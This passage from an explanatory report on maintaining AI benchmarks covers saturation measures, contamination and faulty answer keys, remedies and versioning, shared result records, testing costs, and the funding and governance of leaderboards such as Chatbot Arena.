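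Chance alone also creates a gap between the best and fifth-best scores. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, that gap would average about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.07 with the full test size. Models that answer the same items make some of the same errors, so the real gap would usually be smaller.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the top models being statistically alike and their scores approaching the highest achievable score. When the models are alike but their scores aren't near that maximum, they call it stagnation. Their formula treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Top scores of 42% and 40% on 1,000 items give an index of 0.97, higher than the 0.93 for scores of 92% and 90%. A test with a top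 score of 42% may become informative again without revision when better models arrive.

Maintainers can separately check the highest score a test allows by estimating how many answers in the key are wrong. If 3% are wrong, a best score of 92% leaves about five points for improvement.

### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, 14 of them very high. When they analysed all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Saturation tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more items.

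Part of the size effect is built into the formula. The same scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.98 on 100 items but 0.46 on 100,000. Larger tests can still detect smaller differences, but the study can't show that adding items makes a test harder to master.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is fairly weak. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. These figures also come from different benchmarks at one time. Following each benchmark from its release would give better evidence.

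The study found no clear difference between multiple-choice tests and tests with open answers. English tests were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to tell whether this is true. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%.

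Changing the settings hardly affects the order of the benchmarks but often moves them into different categories:

| Change from the default | Correlation with the default order | Benchmarks in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first with third instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48% |
| Ignore test size (α = 0) | 0.88 | 23% |
| Use full test size (α = 1) | 0.92 | 18% |

Maintainers can therefore use the index to decide which tests to examine first, but it is a poor automatic trigger for retiring one. To decide whether to retire a test, they should compare the leading models' scores item by item, which gives a smaller standard error than comparing their total scores.

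Saturation can also be a good sign. If a test is valid and models have mastered the task, their scores should converge near the top. Such a test can stay in the suite to check that new models haven't lost the skill, but it no longer helps anyone choose between the best models.

### Contamination and wrong answer keys

Contamination affects models unequally, because a model trained after a test appeared is more likely to have the questions in its training data than one trained before. Scores can therefore rise over several years partly because newer models have had more exposure to the questions.

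Errors in the answer key can help reveal that a model has seen it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that works out every answer correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least 30 of the wrong answers. This is hard to explain unless the model has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' responses during training) agreed with the faulty answer key on 78% of the items their audit had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. They note that its training data could have included the test items or that its developers could have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. The responses alone cannot show which happened.

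Faulty items and contamination can occur in the same benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. Scores also increasingly reflected models' exposure to the software projects the tasks came from. A plateau on such a benchmark is weak evidence about programming ability.

### What each remedy does to old scores

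| Remedy | Main purpose | Comparison with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test hidden | Prevent training on the answers | Unaffected while the items stay secret and unchanged |
| Add new items regularly | Limit exposure | Scores move with the difficulty of the new items |
| Collect items that models fail | Keep the test hard | Each round is harder, especially for the models used to choose items |
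| Remove solved items | Spread out the leaders and save money | Scores fall, but maintainers can recalculate old ones from item-level results |
| Correct or remove faulty items | Make full marks achievable | Maintainers can rescore old answers if they kept them |
| Replace the test | Start again with better tasks | The old series ends unless some models take both tests |

Hidden tests preserve a long-term series of results best, since nothing about them has to change. But hiding a test doesn't keep it hard. GLUE had hidden test labels from the start, and models still surpassed the human score because they had become better at the tasks.

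Model developers may also have access to a hidden test. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Maintainers who test a commercial model usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers. Outsiders also cannot check the questions, as with LEPISZCZE's closed datasets, but the benefit of keeping the main set private outweighs these drawbacks. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction, and private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of the weight of its Intelligence Index.

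LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material. Suppose a test has 600 questions and its maintainers replace 100 of them every three months. If a model scores 70% on the old questions but 58% on the new ones, its total score will fall by two points after the first update, even though the model hasn't changed. After 18 months, none of the original questions will remain. Maintainers can measure the change in difficulty by running some models on both the old and new versions at each update. Each of these measurements has its own uncertainty, so comparing scores across more updates adds more error.

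In Dynabench, people write questions that a current model gets wrong. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, and Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an example of a design that resists saturation. But the test is biased against the model that the writers were trying to fool. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of all candidate questions correctly, and writers keep only the questions that A fails. A then scores 0%, while B may score 40% or 50% if it makes different mistakes. Maintainers can reduce this bias by using several unrelated models to select questions and reporting results for those models separately.

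Changing the metric can sometimes separate the top models without new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Maintainers can apply such a metric to older models only if they stored several attempts at each question or can still run those models.

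### Three revisions in October 2026

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index contains revised versions of three tests. Their histories show how much can change under a familiar name.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that models had passed 90% on tests such as MMLU, so researchers could no longer use them to measure the leading models well. Scale AI paid people to report serious errors until 21 March 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes a version with 2,500 questions. The latest version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 refined questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

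Artificial Analysis warns that its old and new scores for this test are not directly comparable. It previously used only the 2,158 text questions, while 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images. Models that cannot process images receive only the text, but the company still grades them on all 1,000 questions. A model that answers 40% of the text questions and none of the image questions would score 29%. Harder questions would therefore explain only part of the change in its score.

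For AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones, leaving 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Models scored two points lower on average, but the median drop was 0.6 points. A few models must therefore have lost much more than the typical one, so subtracting two points from every old score would be a poor conversion. The small median change also doesn't show that the questions are equally hard, because removing easy questions lowers scores while correcting faulty ones tends to raise them.

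CritPt, the test of research-level physics, became too easy faster. It began with 71 unpublished problems. In April 2026 the highest score was 31.4%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026). Six months later, when the problems' creators had revised the test and models could use a tool to run code, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 remaining problems in all five of their attempts. Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 from its index and kept a "hard subset" of 40.

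### The bias from removing solved problems

Removing problems that every leading model solves makes the gaps between them look larger. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the CritPt hard subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models would also solve all 30 of the removed problems, their scores on the full set would be

Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84.0%

Opus: (30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 77.7%.

The gap grows from 6.3 points to 11, but Astra still solves the same number of extra problems. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the smaller test doesn't distinguish the two models any better. It does cost less to run, and it gives physics more influence on the index. At a weight of 10%, Astra's lead adds 1.1 index points instead of 0.63, a substantial difference when the top two models on the index are one point apart.

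For other models, the removal can change the ranking. The models in this table are hypothetical:

| Model | Solved of the 30 removed | Solved of the 40 kept | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven leaders | 30 | 28 | 82.9% | 70.0% |
| Newcomer | 26 | 29 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Older model X | 20 | 4 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Older model Y | 10 | 4 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The newcomer moves ahead of the leader because the maintainers removed four problems that the newcomer could not solve. Models X and Y look equally good on the hard subset, although X solved ten more problems on the full test. A subset chosen for today's leading models is therefore a poor test for small, old or specialised models.

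Luck can add another bias. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and the maintainers keep only the 20 or so that it failed in one run. The model appears unable to solve these problems, but it would solve about 16 of them in a second run. The CritPt rule mostly avoids this because it removed a problem only if seven models each solved it in all five attempts. If every model had a 95% chance of solving a problem, the chance of all 35 attempts succeeding would be only 17%.

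Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 problems and reports the full CritPt v2 score separately. This is the best way to handle such a subset, because readers can use the full score for long-term comparisons and the hard subset to compare the leading models. The extra cost is modest because the test is small.

### Finding faulty items

Maintainers can find many suspicious items in results they already have. If stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to choose the answer in an item's key, the key may be wrong.

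Land and Bikel turned this idea into a statistical test, using the responses of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used a version of item response theory with four parameters:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope. The new parameters are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d, the chance that an extremely strong one does. The researchers estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally. They then fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the responses.

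As a simplified example, suppose 8 of 20 weak models choose the answer in the key, but only 1 of 20 strong models does. A curve that rises with ability can fit no better than a flat line at 9/40, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.53 per model. A falling curve can match the rates in both groups, which gives −0.44. Subtracting the first value from the second gives about +0.1, and a positive difference flags the item.

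Among the 200 items with the highest values, 95% were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules. Others were copied from an older dataset, such as GSM8K, into newer benchmarks built from it. A maintainer who corrects an item should therefore check whether other tests in the suite contain a copy.

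The main weakness of this study is that a language model, GPT-5.4, made the final judgment on which items were mislabelled, based partly on assessments from several other strong models. If leading models make the same mistake, this method could flag a correct answer as an error and the check could confirm it. Maintainers who deleted such items automatically would then remove valid questions that today's best models get wrong. People who know the subject should make the final decision.

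Land and Bikel also tried a simpler method that worked nearly as well. They ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models' answers differed from the answer key, and 91.5% of the top 200 items were mislabelled. A team with a spreadsheet of item-level results can do this in an afternoon.

Tests written by experts also need audits. Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had checked the problems, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The earlier estimate of 5% was far too low, even though mathematicians had written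 and reviewed every problem. Epoch kept the first version online so that readers can still trace old scores.

### When a change makes a new test

Maintainers need a rule for deciding whether old and new scores belong in the same series. A practical one is to continue the series if they can recalculate every old score from stored answers, since they can then update all the scores at once. If models would have to answer again, the revised test counts as a new one.

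| Change | Version | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer documentation | No change | Stay as they are |
| Corrected answer key or grading program | Minor, such as 1.0 to 1.1 | Rescore every model from its stored answers |
| Items removed, none added | Minor, with a separate name for the subset | Recalculate, and keep reporting the full set |
| New items, prompt, tools, time limit or image input | Major, such as 1.1 to 2.0 | Keep under the old number and start a new column |
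| Different task or different claim about ability | New name | Close the old series |

In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis adopted a more robust grading method for CritPt, regraded all its models and raised the index from version 5.0 to 5.0.1. In September, it had extended a time limit in the grading of SciCode, a programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs were failing, and it regraded the old results. Neither change required the models to answer questions again. Under the rule above, AA-Omniscience v1.1 should have been version 2 because it includes new questions.

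For major versions, some models have to take both tests. The number of models matters more than the number of months, since suites can change very quickly. Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later. If the difference between a model's old and new scores has a standard deviation of 4 points across models, the average difference for m models has a standard error of

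4 / √m.

Sixteen models therefore give a standard error of 1 point, and 64 give half a point. These models should range from weak to strong, because a revision can lower weak models' scores without changing strong models' scores. If the differences vary a lot, the maintainers should not publish a conversion formula, but they can still put both versions on a long-term scale as separate tests.

The overlap should also continue until evaluators have run both tests on the next generation of leading models from several developers. Models that existed before the revision may have influenced which items were kept, so their scores cannot show whether the link will hold for later models.

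### When to stop

Maintainers should remove a test from a suite's headline score when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable on two successive checks and the best score is within a few points of the audited ceiling. The second check is needed because a new model may outperform the others. If the leading models are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, maintainers should look for faulty items, add more items or wait.

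An answer key that has leaked or has a large share of wrong answers is more urgent. The maintainers should stop publishing new scores until they repair the test, since every new result may mislead someone. Slow contamination is harder to judge. As with exposed anchor items, the maintainers need similar unpublished questions for comparison. If only the newer models do much better on the published questions than on the unpublished ones, the published questions have probably leaked.

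A test can stay in use after the maintainers retire it from the headline score. An easy test can still be useful for small models, for early stages of training or for languages in which models remain weak. It can also link new results to older ones, provided that the models tested on it are not all at the ceiling.

Replacing a test is expensive, and the new one may be worse. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the best models. Maintainers should therefore start developing a successor while the old test still separates the leaders. If they wait until it is saturated, the link between the two tests will be weak because it depends on scores near the ceiling.

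Sometimes maintainers should close the whole suite. If they can no longer afford to run the most important new models, the ranking becomes misleading even if every test is sound. They should then announce a closing date, stop accepting models and leave the results online. Ai2 did this in 2025, saying its leaderboards would keep showing past results but accept no new submissions. Hugging Face likewise keeps the results of its first leaderboard in the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, where researchers can still look up a model's scores on the 2023 tests.

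## Sharing result records and paying for upkeep

An archived leaderboard preserves its scores, but usually in its own format. Common suites reduce fragmentation by getting testers to run the same tests in the same way. Another approach lets testers run whatever tests they like and standardises only how they record the results. This costs less because nobody has to rerun a model, and it can include scores from suites that have closed.

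### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever, the shared format and collection mentioned earlier, is the largest attempt at this. To design it, Batzner and colleagues collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. They added a field only if an existing source already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it, and other testers could be expected to supply it. Each record describes one run of one model in up to five blocks:

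- **Source:** who produced the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a publication, and whether the tester also developed the model
- **Model:** the model's name and the service or local software that ran it
- **Configuration:** settings such as temperature, maximum length and prompt template
- **Results:** each score with its metric, range and margin of error, and whether higher or lower is better
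- **Item-level answers:** an optional link to the model's answer to each question

The collection includes results from CocoaBench, a test of digital agents. A simplified record of one run might look like this, with gaps where a published table of scores, times and costs would not supply the information:

| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Copied from CocoaBench's published results; tester did not develop the model |
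| Model | openai/gpt-5.4; service not given |
| Configuration | Scaffold: Codex; temperature not given |
| Results | Accuracy 45.1%, higher is better; 377.8 seconds per task; total cost $111.40 |
| Item-level answers | None |

Another record has the same model and accuracy, but it uses the OpenClaw scaffold and has a total cost of $166.30. The two records would look like duplicates in a table that listed only models and scores.

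Item-level answers go in a separate file, where each line gives the prompt, output, reference answer and score for one question. For agents, the file can also include every tool call. Researchers can use these files to fit item response theory (IRT) models without running any evaluations, as Batzner and colleagues did with 69 models' answers to GPQA Diamond. It is unclear whether 69 models are enough to anchor a scale, because fixed calibration has had mixed results with small reference groups.

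Contributors rarely have to fill in records by hand, because converters translate the output of HELM, the Language Model Evaluation Harness and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's testing software) into the shared format. The converters rename fields and also change some values. For example, the Evaluation Harness records whether a higher score is better, while the shared format records whether a lower score is better, so the converter switches true to false and false to true. Volunteers have also written converters for public leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified and RewardBench.

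Contributors can leave out settings they don't know. A stricter format would have excluded most existing results, because few of them name the service that ran the model.

Maintainers do not edit or delete accepted records, except to add notes. To correct a mistake, a contributor submits a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to it. A retracted record stays in the collection with a flag and a reason, so researchers can still repeat earlier analyses on the same data. If two valid runs disagree, as with LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, the collection keeps both. Batzner and colleagues had not yet faced a dispute over a record when they described these rules, so they did not know how well the rules would work.

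### What shared records leave unsolved

A shared format can reveal a disagreement only if at least two parties have tested the same model on the same benchmark, which is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined Every Eval Ever records with benchmark descriptions and matched up different names for the same model. In about 102,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The single-source scores could contain just as many discrepancies, but there are no second scores to compare them with.

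Even when a discrepancy shows up, the records may lack the information to explain it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results were missing at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside tester had reported the same result, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The share of results with a missing setting is now 78% in EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the live version of the tool. That version counts only the settings that apply to each result, which may explain part of the drop.

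The collection also depends on what people choose to contribute, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. The format works best for text tests of single models and only partly supports images, human votes and groups of agents. Converting a record to the format does not correct errors in the original run. If a tester cut off a model's answers too early, the converted record will still contain the wrong score.

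### Which kind of fragmentation each tool removes

Unified test software is used before the results exist. Catwalk, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave many models and datasets a common interface. Unitxt, a library from IBM, lets researchers share the steps that prepare data and score answers. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes it as a joint project of the UK institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute.

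Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and its Community Evals feature displays scores on model pages and leaderboards. UK AISI's list of Inspect extensions includes Evaljobs, which runs tests on Hugging Face's processors and shares the results and code.

| Approach | Different tasks and datasets | Different procedures | Different records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common suite | Removed for the models it tests | Removed for the models it tests | Removed within the suite |
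| Unified test software | Remain, because users choose their tests | Removed if users keep the same version and settings | Removed among users of the software |
| Every Eval Ever | Remain | Remain, but easier to see | Largely removed |
| Results on Hugging Face | Remain | Remain unless testers share code and settings | Easier to find, but may lack details |

A suite can use all of these together. Its maintainers might run the core tests in Inspect, export every result to Every Eval Ever and display a summary on Hugging Face. Outsiders could then combine the suite's results with other results, even if the suite later closed.

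### What it costs to run the tests

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark and answers of only 20 tokens. At the highest price they use, running one model on one benchmark costs $1.60, including grading by a second model. At the same price, a reasoning model that wrote 2,000 tokens per answer would cost $50 for its output alone. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the cost of testing current models.

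Agent tests cost much more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. That is an average of about $4,400 per model, though costs vary enormously:

| Test | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) | $4 to $1,600 |
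| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | About $9,500 |

A high price does not guarantee a better result. On Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

At the leaderboard's average cost per model, adding 30 models a year would cost about $133,000 with one run each. Agents' results vary between runs, so a careful tester might want eight runs, which would raise the bill to more than $1 million. Shortening the tests would save less than it does for question-answering benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for some question-answering benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while largely preserving the ranking, but for agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused testing new models to work on reliability.

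Publishing item-level results could spread these costs. If one group has paid $9,500 for a PaperBench run and released the full record, a second group can study the run's failures without paying again. The second group would still have to pay to test a new model or use a changed procedure.

### Keeping the code working: MTEB and Inspect Evals

Maintainers also have to pay people to check submissions and repair software. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the parent project of MMTEB, originally took its leaderboard scores from developers' own pages on Hugging Face. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to a central repository, where people submit results for public review along with code for running the model. The change exposed hidden differences in procedure. For example, some models are designed for search requests that begin with "query:",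 and models in the BGE family scored far below their reported results until the maintainers added support for such prefixes.

The maintainers gave separate version numbers to tasks, datasets, models and code so that users can tell exactly what produced a score. But while expanding the suite to more languages, they sometimes labelled releases as minor updates even though the changes broke users' programs. Frequent users complained, and the maintainers have since worked harder to keep new releases compatible with old ones.

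Another rule had an unintended effect. MTEB calculates how much of a benchmark is new to a model:

zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all datasets in the benchmark).

A model trained on two of 40 datasets would score 95%, the share of datasets it was not trained on. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or whose training data were unknown. This hid models whose developers admitted using two of the datasets but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. After complaints, the maintainers replaced the filter with one that gives users this information without hiding honest developers' models.

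Inspect Evals also relied on volunteers, but their managers were paid. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week groups in which one manager oversees five to ten engineers who adapt published tests. The volunteers check that a model's score is within 5% of the original result. To save money, they often run only 10% to 20% of the items or spend at most $100. On 100 items, a score of 50% has a standard error of five points. If the limit means five percentage points, a correct adaptation would therefore fail about a third of the time, so it makes sense to run more items after a failed check before looking for a bug.

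The UK institute paid for most of the maintenance. In a 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact reported a £53,000 contract for September to November, enough for 1.2 of the three full-time posts it had asked for. An extra $50,000 would bring the three-month budget to £90,000, equivalent to £360,000 a year, and pay for all three posts. Several grant-makers supplied the money, and two said a larger funder should take over. Users at government institutes were repeating quality checks because they did not fully trust the adapted tests.

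By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 tests, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all working in one package. An update that one test needed could break another. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that since 8 May, developers of new tests keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Automated checks can block a submission that does not run, has an inaccurate description or poses a security risk, although maintainers can override them. Most other quality checks inform users but do not block submissions.

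This should reduce the central team's work and prevent an update to one test from breaking another. But each test now needs its own reliable maintainer, and a test could stay listed after everyone has lost interest in its code. The central code has also become less open to volunteers. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, only pre-approved contributors can submit changes. Others can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. The London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains the collection.

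### What happened to Papers With Code

CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that Meta closed Papers With Code, which it owned, in July 2025. Several counts used earlier came from that site. Its web address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers, and the leaderboards are gone. CodeSOTA runs a competing site, so it has an interest in making the gap left by the closure seem large, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025 and confirms that the data remain public.

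The last copy is on GitHub as files of papers, methods, datasets and results. Researchers can use it to repeat the earlier studies of how concentrated dataset use had become, but they cannot extend those studies beyond mid-2025 without collecting new data. The handover also confused contributors. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration* (Arnaud), a researcher whose dataset had disappeared asks whether to upload it again, and nobody in the discussion can explain what is happening.

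An open licence and a complete export saved the historical record, but neither obliged anyone to update it. Every Eval Ever faces a similar risk because its collection is on one company's platform, even though the University of Edinburgh, the non-profit EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly host the coalition behind it. Regularly copying the collection to a university or national archive would be an inexpensive way to protect it.

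### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard with enough funding to survive can still treat developers unequally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from Chatbot Arena on two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions of Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions were each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

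Developers also received very different amounts of data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. To test whether such data give an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's own prompts. This is good evidence that developers can adapt a model to the Arena, but not that the model becomes better at other tasks.

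They also found that 205 of the 243 models were effectively gone from the site, though the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained about how rarely the Arena showed its model. The operators responded in December 2024 with a policy promising consistent sampling.

The operators disputed the study when it appeared, arguing that one developer's decision to submit more models does not make the site unfair to others, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for unreleased models the public cannot try. The second point is a reasonable argument against listing every private version. But choosing the best of 27 still gives a statistical advantage, and the operators could publish the number of versions tested without naming them. Singh and colleagues recommend going further by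 limiting private versions to about three at a time and not allowing scores to be withdrawn.

### Who should maintain a suite

The choice of maintainer affects who can influence the results and how long the suite is likely to last. These are broad tendencies, and individual organisations can differ:

| Maintainer | Independence | Speed | Access to closed models | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
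| University group | Usually high, unless developers fund it | Slow when tests are expensive | Mostly public services | Depends on grants and a few researchers |
| Company | Depends on owners, customers and partners | Usually fast | Often good | Good while the project suits the owner |
| Volunteers | Mixed, since some work for developers | Uneven | Mostly public services | Weak without paid coordinators |
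| Public institute | Independent of sellers but not of government | Moderate | Sometimes before release | Depends on public budgets |

Public status does not guarantee access to models. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outsiders can test models before release only if developers voluntarily cooperate. Some testers had days instead of weeks, and several often shared one connection with strict usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". A suite that needs early access is therefore vulnerable to pressure from the developers whose models it ranks. Waiting for public release delays the results, but the suite's maintainers can then pay for access like any other customer.

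For a general suite, the best arrangement is probably a small paid team at a non-profit or university, funded by several public and charitable sources. Volunteers can add tests and languages, and companies can donate computing as long as they have no say over which results appear. The team should give every developer the same number of private trials and disclose how many each one used. It should budget for repairs as well as new runs, and set aside enough money at the start to export the records and hand them over if the funding ends.
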